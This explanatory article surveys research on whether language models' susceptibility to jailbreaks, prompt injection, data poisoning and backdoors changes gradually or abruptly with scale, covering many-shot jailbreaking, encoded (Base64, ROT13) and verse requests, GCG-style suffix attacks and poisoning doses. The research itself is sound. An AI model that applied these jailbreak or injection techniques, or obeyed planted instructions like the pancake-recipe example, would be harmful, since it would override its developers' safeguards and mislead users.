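# Do AI models' weaknesses to attack grow gradually with scale or appear abruptly?

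## What "abrupt" and "scale" mean for attacks on AI models

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, and much of that improvement has been steady enough to forecast. But some abilities seemed to be missing from small models and present in large ones, with little warning. It is less clear whether the weaknesses that attackers can exploit appear gradually or abruptly. A developer who attacks a small model wants to know whether the result carries over to the next, larger model and its safety margin, which is the difference between the attack effort a system can withstand and the effort its likely attackers can make.

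### Size, computation and loss

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. The largest models have billions of them and possibly trillions, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Training computation is the total number of floating-point operations in the training run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a common approximation, C ≈ 6ND, where C is training computation, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the run. The factor of six comes from the operations each token uses per parameter, which are about two in the forward pass through the model and four in the backward pass, when the training program calculates corrections.

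"Scale" can mean parameter count or training compute, and a model with fewer parameters can use more compute. Gopher, a model from 2021, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, from 2022, had a quarter of the parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, both took between 5 and 6 × 10²³ operations to train, with Chinchilla taking slightly more.

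Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a single token, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Average loss falls with scale in a regular way, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α). C is the amount of computation, L∞ is the loss that remains however much computation is used, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the rest shrinks. This is a power law, so the loss above L∞ plots as a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponents are small. An early estimate for parameter count put α at about 0.076, which means that doubling a model's size multiplies its loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. That reduction of five per cent per doubling is slow, but dependable enough that developers use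 small training runs to plan expensive ones.

### Emergent abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can change smoothly with scale even when performance on particular tasks does not. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that this is still the definition researchers use most. In a well-known early example, three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The last step is a thirteenfold increase in size with no model in between, so these results can't show how sudden the change was.

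*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) recounts that many people took emergence as evidence against forecasting. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) identified two properties in reports of emergence, sharpness and unpredictability, and argued that the apparent jumps come from measuring gradual change with all-or-nothing scores.

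The definition of an emergent ability also works for vulnerabilities, though a vulnerability isn't an ability in the ordinary sense. A weakness would be emergent if an attack failed on smaller models but worked on larger ones, and no one could have predicted the change from the failures on the smaller models.

### Four kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's official taxonomy of attacks. Its categories include poisoning, direct and indirect prompt injection, and misuse, according to the OECD's summary. Research on scale mostly concerns four kinds of attack, some of which overlap.

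A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to give away the ending of a film. The model refuses a plain request for the ending, but gives it when a user writes the same request in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a jailbreak as a transformation of a plain request. Re-encoding the request is one such transformation, and adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's" is another.

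In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model has to process, and the model follows them against its user's or developer's wishes. For example, an attacker might add a line to a web page instructing any AI that reads it to finish with a pancake recipe. The victim is the user who asks an assistant to summarise the page and gets a summary with a pancake recipe at the end.

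*Data poisoning* happens earlier. The attacker plants examples in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. For example, a model trained on enough web pages about a fictional moon of Jupiter named Bertram may list Bertram among the planet's moons.

A *backdoor* is misbehaviour that a model learns in training but shows only when a cue, called the trigger, is present. Poisoning is a common way to plant one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used it to make one model switch from English to German after a trigger and others produce gibberish. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

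### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report the result of an attack as an attack success rate (ASR), but studies define it differently. In some, it is the share of attempts that succeed. For example, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports a public contest, divides the number of successful attacks by the number of chats. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that in much of the jailbreak literature, ASR is the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded, however many tries that took. For a backdoor, it is normally the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour.

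The label ASR@N removes some of the ambiguity, because it means the share of harmful requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If every attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with p = 0.01, where one attempt succeeds 1% of the time and 90 attempts with the same attack yield at least one success about 60% of the time. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the average success rate for a single attempt doesn't determine ASR@N. If half of the requests had p = 0.02 and the other half had p = 0, the average would still be 1%, but ASR@N could never exceed 50%.

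Mixing up the two kinds of rate has led to bad comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an earlier study of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from picking the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested a smaller Llama 2 model on a different set of plain requests, with no jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the output more random, and got an ASR@50 of 83%.

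### Refusing and being unable

A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean that the model recognises the attack and refuses, or that it is too weak to understand the request or carry it out. In a study of scale, these are nearly opposite findings.

For example, suppose one model complies with 90% of malicious requests but can carry out only 10% of those, while another complies with 10% and can carry out 90% of those. Both have an ASR of 9%. If both became able to carry out every request they comply with, and their compliance rates stayed the same, the first model's ASR would rise to 90% and the second's to only 10%. A developer who knew only the original ASR could not have predicted which increase to expect.

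Common scoring methods blur the difference between a model that can't do something and one that refuses to. One method searches the response for refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reproduces a list of these phrases that includes "I am unable" and "is not capable of", so a response saying that the model can't do something is counted as a refusal. The method can also count failed attacks as successes. When Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, phrase-matching gave an attack success rate of 96.0%. A second language model, instructed to check for a specific and convincing answer, gave 2.7%. That judge could be wrong too, but the researchers read the 50 final responses selected from one of the three target models and found that 31 neither refused nor complied, and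 merely translated the request back into English.

Attacks on agents, models that act through software tools, often need several steps, which makes it easier to see when an attack fails because the model can't complete it. *When the Manual Lies*, a 2026 benchmark of malicious instructions planted in tool descriptions, reports that the five most capable models carried out the instructions in over 89% of cases, while some weaker ones "failed safely" because they could not follow the steps. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which tests agents that act in the physical world, no model refused anything, but the ASR of GPT-6-Astra rose from 72% at its low reasoning setting to 94% at its high one. A change in willingness to refuse therefore can't explain the rise.

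A model that complies with a harmful request may still answer it poorly. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbroken Claude models on ordinary benchmark questions. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%.

Researchers have found partial remedies. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, count an attack only on cases the model handled correctly beforehand. That works well for classification tasks such as spotting spam. For harmful requests, it means counting only those the model first refused, and a small model may still be unable to answer once its refusal is gone. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) varies how much work an injected instruction demands, from a task on the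 current page to one several pages away. If the agent seems to resist only the longer tasks, it is probably unable to complete them rather than resisting the attack. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) adopts an approach from a test of web agents and reports two rates: how often an injection diverts the agent at all, and how often the agent completes the attacker's task.

An attack success rate is sometimes low because the test was incomplete. *INFUSE* (2026) lists a rate of 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but warns against reading it as robustness, because a spending cap cut the runs short.

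### Three axes

People discussing whether attacks "scale" often conflate three quantities. The first is the size of the model. The second is the attacker's effort, which can mean more attempts, more computation spent searching for a good prompt, or a longer prompt (one jailbreak that Nguyen and colleagues tested puts twenty examples of harmful compliance before the request). The third is the dose, which applies only to poisoning and is the number of poisoned documents the model is trained on.

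A curve can be smooth along one axis and sharp, flat or ragged along another. Howe and colleagues attacked classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open models, with sizes from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. The attack success rate (ASR) rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation, but the effect of model size depended on the task. For judging film reviews, ASR fell from almost 100% on the smallest model to under 20% on the largest. For spam, models became *easier* to attack over one stretch in which the number of parameters grew more than fiftyfold. The size curve also depends on the attacker's effort, because an attack that always fails or always works gives a flat line however much the models differ. Howe and colleagues therefore had to tune the attack's strength to each task.

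To study poisoning, Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to install the gibberish backdoor. With 250, the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models had seen over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, it failed. Success therefore didn't vary with model size but rose sharply with the number of poisoned documents, though they tested no number between 100 and 250. Calling this attack "abrupt" without saying that the jump came from adding poisoned documents would mislead anyone planning for a larger model.

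### A working test of abruptness

Following the definition of emergence, a change with model size can reasonably be called abrupt if it happens between neighbouring sizes and a curve fitted to the smaller sizes would not have predicted it. To test this, researchers can attack several models from one family with the same attack, effort and judge, fit a curve to the results for all but the largest model, and check whether it predicts the largest model's result.

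A steep rise alone doesn't count as abrupt. Attack success rates of 1%, 5%, 20% and 56% at four evenly spaced sizes look dramatic on a chart, but the odds of success grow about fivefold at each step, and a fit to the first three would have come close to the fourth. Berti and colleagues use a different sequence, 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, to discuss a numerical emergence score. Here the first three rates double each time, so extrapolating from them gives about 40%, far below the observed 90%. The score divides the total rise by a typical step between neighbouring sizes, giving 85/10, or 8.5. Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100, which Berti and colleagues think is too strict. Testing a forecast against held-out results avoids the dispute over that threshold, but people can still disagree about which curve to fit and how large a miss to tolerate.

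*Predict before you train* (2026) reports a successful forecast of this kind in particle physics. A fit to 136 combinations of model size and computation predicted to within 1% the loss of five larger models, which used up to 113 times as much computation as any model in the fit. Attack data are rarely that good. With 50 test requests, a common number, an attack with a true success rate of 1% will show no successes about 60% of the time, and a weakness may then seem to appear abruptly in the next larger model. Testing models of widely spaced sizes can also make a gradual change look abrupt.

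There are three views about what such tests will find. The first is that susceptibility changes gradually with scale, so measurements on smaller models can predict how susceptible larger ones will be. The second is that a weakness appears once a model is capable enough to be attacked in a given way, such as when it first becomes able to follow a multi-step injected instruction. The third is that how a developer trains a model matters more than how large or capable it is.

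## The view that vulnerability changes gradually

If vulnerability changes gradually, a developer can run some low-effort attacks, fit a curve to the results and estimate how well a stronger attack would work or how vulnerable a larger model would be. The best support for this view comes from the classifier experiments by Howe and colleagues and from research on many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant misbehaving. Both produced smooth curves, but most of the curves show how vulnerability changes with the attacker's effort rather than with model size.

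### Attack success and computation

Howe and colleagues attacked the Pythia models, which suit comparisons across sizes because they share their training text and procedure. The researchers also used Qwen2.5, a stronger family from the Chinese company Alibaba, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. To make a classifier, they replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that picks between two labels, then trained the modified model on 20,000 examples of a task. The six tasks were spotting spam, judging film reviews, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless of two conversations, checking a password and picking the longer of two words. In a seventh task, StrongREJECT, they gave harmful requests to the chat versions of Qwen2.5, and a second language model judged whether the chat models had answered.

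The experiments used three attacks, each of which adds a short string of tokens to the input. RandomToken tries ten random tokens at a time until the model makes a mistake or the attack reaches its preset limit. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) starts with ten arbitrary tokens and swaps them one at a time, using the model's gradients to find promising swaps. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens step by step, keeping the seven best candidates at each step.

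The smooth rise in attack success with the attacker's computation held across models, sizes and attacks, and Howe and colleagues describe it with a straight line:

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a · log₁₀(κ) + b

Here p is the attack success rate (ASR), κ is the attacker's computation, and a and b are constants that depend on the model, the task and the attack. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), and ten times the computation multiplies them by 10^a. Suppose a is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time. A hundred times the computation would raise the success rate to about 9%, and another hundredfold increase would raise it to about 50%. Someone who had measured a and b with attacks that used little computation could have forecast these rates, provided the same relationship held at higher levels of computation, even though the rates look like a sudden jump on a chart.

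To compare models of different sizes fairly, the researchers measured the attacker's computation as a fraction of the computation used to pretrain the model. By this measure, larger models usually had a smaller slope a, so extra computation helped the attacker less. But in BEAST attacks on the Pythia spam classifiers, the larger models had steeper curves.

### Model size gives a noisier picture

Among the Pythia classifiers, size improved robustness most clearly on film reviews. It could reduce robustness on spam, where the GCG attack succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter model than against the 123.7-million-parameter one. Size seemed to make no difference on the word-length task. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on choosing the harmless conversation, but not on spam.

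Chance variation in training partly obscures the effect of size. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a preliminary report on the same project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) took several snapshots from the last 3% of pretraining for Pythia models with up to about 1 billion parameters, and turned each snapshot into a classifier. Using a different snapshot of the same model, or a different random seed, could change robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. The researchers suggest that training can reach many solutions that work equally well on ordinary inputs but differ under attack, and that size has little effect on which one it reaches. They found no clean formula linking size to attack success rate, but note that the rate clusters near 0% and 100%, which could hide one.

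Claims that vulnerability appears abruptly are hard to judge because most model families have only one model at each size. A jump between neighbouring sizes may just be due to chance variation in a single training run.

Results were more consistent on the refusal task, StrongREJECT, where each larger Qwen2.5 model was more robust than the one below it. Unlike the classifiers, these models had gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues believe the larger ones were more robust because they learned more from it. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model family and one task, and the smallest model refused only about 56% of the harmful requests even before the attack.

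### Adversarial training and the cost of defence

In adversarial training, researchers attack a model, add the attacked inputs and their correct answers to its training data, retrain it and repeat. Howe and colleagues generated 200 new attacked examples per round and trained on a mixture of 1,000 attacked and ordinary examples, strengthening the attack over successive rounds. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each round required more.

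After adversarial training, the attack success rate still rose smoothly with the attacker's computation, but from a lower starting point. On the spam task, adversarial training that used only 0.001% as much computation as pretraining cut the success rate of a fixed-strength attack on Pythia from 50% to under 10%.

The protection carried over to some new attacks. When the attacker put tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker put them at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

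In the preliminary report, training against RandomToken also helped against GCG only in models above about 100 million parameters, which the researchers called a phase transition. In the finished study, with the same pair of attacks, small models gained more than large ones. That reversal is a good reason to distrust a jump that appears in a single set of runs.

For each model size, Howe and colleagues then plotted the computation used for adversarial training against the computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate, on logarithmic axes. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the training computation doubles the computation the attacker needs. Every slope was below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a developer would have to quadruple the training computation to double what the attacker needs. If both sides double their computation, the attacker therefore benefits more. The slopes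 were even less favourable to the defender when the attack method was not used in training.

Even so, the researchers think defenders may eventually gain the advantage as models grow, because the position of each line matters as well as its slope. The line shifted up and to the left for larger models, meaning the attacker needed more resources relative to the defender. If the shift continues, attacking a large enough model will take more resources than defending it, even if every line still has a slope below 1.

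This extrapolates from classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters, and the trend may not continue. The comparison also sets adversarial training, which a developer does once per model, against an attack on a single input. Someone who wants to attack thousands of inputs separately has to repeat the attack thousands of times.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the attacker writes a fake conversation where an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, then puts the real request at the end. Each fake exchange is called a "shot", and the number of shots is a natural measure of the attacker's effort. The attack became practical when context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million.

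Against Anthropic's Claude 2.0, requests for deceptive content succeeded 0.4% of the time with one shot, 1.2% with eight, 18% with 32, 51% with 128 and 73% with 205. Requests about illegal or regulated goods succeeded 57% of the time with 205 shots but never with eight or fewer, so tests that stopped at eight would have missed this weakness.

Anil and colleagues found the sign by measuring the probability the model gave to a harmful response, instead of counting successes. They took the negative logarithm of that probability, which falls towards zero as the response becomes more likely, and averaged it over many requests. With n shots, the average followed a power law:

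−E[log P(harmful response)] = C · n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting height, α sets how fast the value falls as shots are added, and K is the level it approaches with unlimited shots. If K is zero, the relation is a straight line on log-log axes.

For a yes-or-no question where "yes" is the harmful answer, with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, each fourfold increase in shots halves the negative logarithm of the probability of "yes". As the number of shots rises from 1 to 4, 16 and 64, the negative logarithm falls from 8 to 4, 2 and 1, and the probability rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14% and 37%. This illustrates the metric critique, because the line is straight throughout on log-log axes, but a small test that only counted harmful answers would probably show none at first and then a sharp rise.

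On questions that test for signs of psychopathy, results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B followed straight lines, as Claude's did, once there were enough shots. About 128 shots were enough to make all five models adopt the harmful behaviour.

### Why examples add up gradually

Anil and colleagues think the cause is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. For instance, a model shown a few English words with their French translations will translate the next word. When the researchers gave ordinary question-and-answer examples to the model from which Anthropic built Claude 2.0, its performance also followed power laws. If the weakness and this useful ability share a mechanism, it could be difficult to remove the weakness without damaging the ability.

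The researchers also derived a power law from a simplified model in which the network condenses each example into a vector and one component averages the vectors. Because the examples vary randomly, the average of n vectors differs from its long-run value by an error whose variance shrinks as 1/n. To a first approximation, errors in opposite directions cancel out. The next term in the approximation doesn't cancel, so the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, a power law with an exponent of −1. The researchers didn't test whether real models work this way.

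Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer another explanation. They treat the model as weighing up hypotheses about what kind of text it is reading, such as a conversation with a safe assistant or with a harmful one. In the simplest version, each example multiplies the odds of the harmful hypothesis by a constant r:

odds after n examples = starting odds × r^n

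If each example multiplies the odds by the same factor, r = 1.1, starting odds of 1 to 10,000 become even after about 97 examples. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models that handle more than text, and adds that harmless examples count as evidence the other way.

Arora and colleagues fitted their formula to seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and it did about as well as the power law. They do not conclude that language models reason this way, because formulas not based on that theory fit equally well.

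Some evidence also comes from inside the models. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the internal representation of a fixed harmful request in two models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. As the number of examples in the prompt rose from one to two, four, eight and 16, the representation moved progressively from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. These positions come from a two-dimensional projection of a much larger space, which may leave out a good deal. But the result suggests how a gradual internal change could produce a fairly sudden change in behaviour, if the model refuses on one side of a boundary and complies on the other.

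### What safety training changed

When Anil and colleagues tracked the power law through safety training, C rose and α hardly changed, so the line on the logarithmic chart shifted upwards without getting flatter. The same happened when they trained models specifically to give harmless answers to many-shot attacks of up to ten shots. A single harmful request became less likely to succeed, but extra shots reduced that protection as fast as before.

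When K = 0 in the formula, it takes (C/L)^(1/α) shots to bring the negative logarithm down to a level L. If α is 0.5, doubling C quadruples the number of shots. That might be enough to protect a model with a short context window, but the attack still works with enough shots, and combining many-shot jailbreaking with another jailbreak can offset some of the increase.

Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The tuning lowered the starting odds of harmful behaviour but didn't stop examples from raising them. Under their formula, if r is 1.1, cutting the starting odds tenfold adds about 24 shots, whether the attack previously needed 50 or 500. Under the power law, the same defence instead multiplies the number of shots needed. The two formulas fit about equally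 well, so the choice between them can change the forecast a lot, even when everyone agrees that the curve is smooth.

More recent work suggests that training can flatten the line after all. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) combined two defences on Llama 3.1 8B. The first, input sanitisation, removes the markers that show who is speaking, so an attacker has to invent fake ones. The second is fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples, which included many-shot attacks with real and fake markers, each ending in a proper response. Together the defences greatly reduced the slope and in some tests removed it. In a test with 48 shots encouraging the model to insult its user, two AI judges rated only 3% and 4% of the original model's responses as appropriate. After fine-tuning alone, they rated 97% and 100% as appropriate.

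Ackerman and Panickssery think their result differs from that of Anil and colleagues because their training data included fake markers. (Panickssery worked on both studies.) For one set of harmful questions, some slope remained, and they extrapolated it to estimate that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. Such forecasts should be possible if vulnerability changes gradually, but they couldn't check this one because it is about four times the 8,192-token window they worked with. They also tested only one model, a small one.

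Chen and colleagues tried a lighter remedy, adding a single fixed example of a refusal after the user's request. They reasoned that if harmful examples push the model's internal state in one direction, a safe example can push it back. This substantially reduced the attack success rate in both open and commercial models, without retraining. Adding text to the prompt had also worked in the original study, where warnings before and after a 205-shot attack cut its success rate on deceptive requests from 61% to 2%. Putting 20 examples of refusals at the front cut the rate only to 54%.

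### How much of this concerns model size

Most of these smooth curves come from increasing the attacker's effort against a fixed model, through more search steps, more examples or repeated attempts. But even with a fixed model, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that ASR on open models didn't rise steadily with prompt length and jumped near the maximum length.

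There is less evidence on size, and it is mixed. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer shots to reach a given success probability, and their curves were steeper, which made them easier to attack, whereas larger models were harder to attack on StrongREJECT. Both trends could be gradual, but a developer who knew only that vulnerability changes smoothly with size could not predict whether the next model would be safer or easier to attack.

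Anil and colleagues did find one formula that covers both model size and number of shots, using older Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. It is the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as the number of shots grows and one that shrinks as the number of parameters grows, so α is the same at every size. The formula fitted two ordinary benchmarks, on common misconceptions and school mathematics, but not the psychopathy questions, the test closest to a jailbreak.

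Other comparisons are no more decisive. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the attack success rate (ASR) fell gradually with model size in T5, an older family from Google, and on most datasets in Meta's OPT, but hardly changed between two sizes of Llama. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between size and ASR across seven models, but with so few models the correlation is not statistically significant.

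The case for gradual change would be convincing if a curve fitted to the smaller models in a family correctly predicted the attack success rate of a larger one. Neither Howe and colleagues nor Anil and colleagues report such a test. Their curves can help a developer estimate how well a model will resist stronger attacks, but the developer would have to measure the curve again for the next model.

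## The view that vulnerabilities appear once a model is capable enough

The main argument for thresholds is that some attacks rely on an ability in the target model, so they can't work on models without it. For example, a model that can't read a code won't answer a harmful request written in it, whether or not anyone has trained the model to refuse. A later model that reads the code easily may well answer. Tests on the earlier model wouldn't have revealed this risk, because the attack failed for a reason unrelated to safety. Many-shot jailbreaking similarly relies on in-context learning.

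### Understanding and compliance

The chance that such an attack works is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(understands) × P(complies given understanding)

P(understands) is the share of attacks the model understands, and P(complies given understanding) is the share of those it complies with.

The two can move in opposite directions as models grow. In this invented example, larger models understand more attacks but comply with fewer of the ones they understand:

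| Model | Understands | Complies, if it understands | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5% | 70% | 3.5% |
| Second | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Third | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Largest | 98% | 10% | 9.8% |

The attack success rate (ASR) rises tenfold over the first three model sizes, even though safety training works better with each increase in size, because the model's understanding grows faster than its compliance falls. By the third size the model understands nearly everything, so its understanding can barely grow further, and falling compliance then lowers the ASR.

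A developer who had tested only the three smaller models would forecast the largest model's ASR poorly. Extending a straight line through the log-odds of success, the kind of line Howe and colleagues fitted to attackers' computation, gives about 74%, but the actual figure was 9.8%. Forecasting understanding and compliance separately and multiplying the results gives about 27%, which is still much too high but does predict a fall.

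### Requests in code

*Jailbroken*, by Alexander Wei (not the Wei who defined emergent abilities), Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), explained why a model might understand a harmful request and still not refuse it. A model learns to read Base64, among many other things, from a large and varied body of text. Safety training uses far less text, most of it ordinary language, so the model may learn to refuse a request in English but not the same request in Base64. The paper calls this mismatched generalisation. It also describes competing objectives, where an attacker words a request so that being helpful conflicts with being safe. That weakness doesn't depend on any new ability. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from both ideas.

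Wei and his co-authors sent 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and sorted the responses by hand. When the requests were encoded in Base64, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one, refused two and gave unclear responses to the other 29. It also failed on a harmless request in Base64, which suggests that it couldn't read Base64. GPT-4 answered 11 and refused 21. If an unclear response means that the model didn't understand the request, both models complied with about a third of the requests they understood, and the rise in attack success rate from 3% to 34% came entirely from better understanding. Three requests are too few to show that the compliance rate stayed the same, but the increase in understood requests from three to 32 is far too large to be chance.

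By contrast, role-play attacks, which ask the model to act as a character with no rules, worked less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The success rate of one popular version fell from 97% of requests to 75%, and that of another fell from 97% to 50%. On both models, every request succeeded with at least one of the attacks tested. An attacker who tried them all would therefore have noticed no threshold, because the new ability provided another method of attacking a model that was already vulnerable.

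Wei and colleagues expected later models to be vulnerable to attacks in more codes. GPT-4 struggled with ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and gave unclear responses 62% of the time, but they suggested that GPT-5 might manage it. GPT-4o could already do so. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that it decoded 98% of requests in ROT13, with an ASR of 24%. It also decoded every request in Base64, but with an ASR of only 10%, compared with 34% for GPT-4 a year earlier. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests and judges. Still, the pattern resembles the rise and fall in the invented example, and Handa and colleagues think developers had added common codes to their safety training.

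They then tested four models on 50 requests written in codes that safety training was unlikely to include. All four decoded a simple word-swapping code at least 82% of the time. GPT-4o was the hardest to attack, with an ASR of 40%, followed by Llama 3.1 70B at 54%, Gemini 1.5 Flash at 66% and Llama 3.1 8B at 88%. When the researchers added a second code on top, GPT-4o still decoded 92% of the requests, while no other model decoded more than 8%. GPT-4o's ASR rose to 78%, making it the most vulnerable of the four, while the ASR fell to 46% for both Llama models and 24% for Gemini.

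That is probably the best evidence for a threshold in jailbreaking, but the same results show that it isn't strict. Llama 3.1 8B didn't fully decode any of the double-coded requests, yet nearly half of the attacks succeeded. Handa and colleagues found that models often decode part of a sentence and guess the rest, which their measure counts as a failure to decode. They also added a line in plain language to steer the answer, which may sometimes have revealed the topic.

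Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, measured understanding more directly. They read 382 sets of responses from eight models to requests in a word-swapping code and judged whether each model had understood as well as whether it had complied. When the attack came in a single message, GPT-3.5 understood 25% of the requests, while Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B understood 93.5%. The average ASR was 21.0% overall and 28.7% among the requests that the models understood. General ability did not fully predict understanding, since GPT-4o understood only 52% and the older GPT-4 77%. The researchers counted every refusal as understanding, although a model might refuse just because a message looks strange, so they may have overestimated understanding and underestimated compliance among the understood requests.

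In one of their comparisons, some attack prompts also told the model to write its answer in code. This made almost no difference to the overall ASR, which was 20.2% with the extra instruction and 21.7% without it. But among the requests that the models understood, the ASR was 38.6% with the instruction and 22.9% without it. The instruction made the attack harder to follow but also harder to refuse for models that could follow it, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. If later models have no trouble with the coded answer and comply just as often with requests they understand, the overall ASR should rise towards 38.6%.

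A defence can also depend on a model's understanding. Developers often use a second model to filter harmful messages, but as Wei and colleagues point out, a filter that can't read Base64 can't flag a request written in it. They argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Gibbs and colleagues tested this with coded attacks spread over several messages. NeMo Guardrails, an existing filter, missed 62% of the attacks when it ran on GPT-3.5 and could see the whole conversation. On GPT-4 it caught them all, but it also blocked 96% of harmless coded conversations. The researchers' own filter, running on GPT-4, caught every attack and blocked about 2% of the harmless conversations.

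### Requests in verse

Figurative language may work like a code, because a reader has to interpret a metaphor to find the request in it. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent them to 25 models in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025). They report that smaller models refused more often than larger ones from the same company. In the GPT-5 family, the attack success rate was 0% for nano (the smallest), 5% for mini and 10% for the full model.

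With 20 poems, those percentages represent zero, one and two successes, which is very weak evidence. The researchers also had a language model turn 1,200 harmful requests into verse, and the GPT-5 models' attack success rates came out in the same order, at 1.5%, 3.7% and 6.1%. With the requests in plain prose, all three rates were between 0.8% and 2.2%, so most of the difference seems to come from the verse.

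Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models can't work out what the poem is asking for, or that they refuse when an input is unusual. They didn't test either explanation, and their scoring can't separate them, because the judges marked a response as safe whether the model refused or misunderstood the request and commented harmlessly on the poem. Sending the models harmless requests in verse would help tell the two explanations apart, because a model that couldn't interpret the verse would answer the wrong question, while an overcautious one would refuse.

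Other model families don't show the same pattern. On the 1,200 machine-written poems, the attack success rate (ASR) for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss was 23% at 20 billion parameters and 9% at 120 billion. The rates for Google's three Gemini 2.5 models were all between 64% and 67%. ASR varied much more between companies, from 5% for Anthropic's models to 72% for DeepSeek's. Some small models may be protected because they can't read poetry, but Bisconti and colleagues don't establish this.

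### Prompt injection and the inverted U

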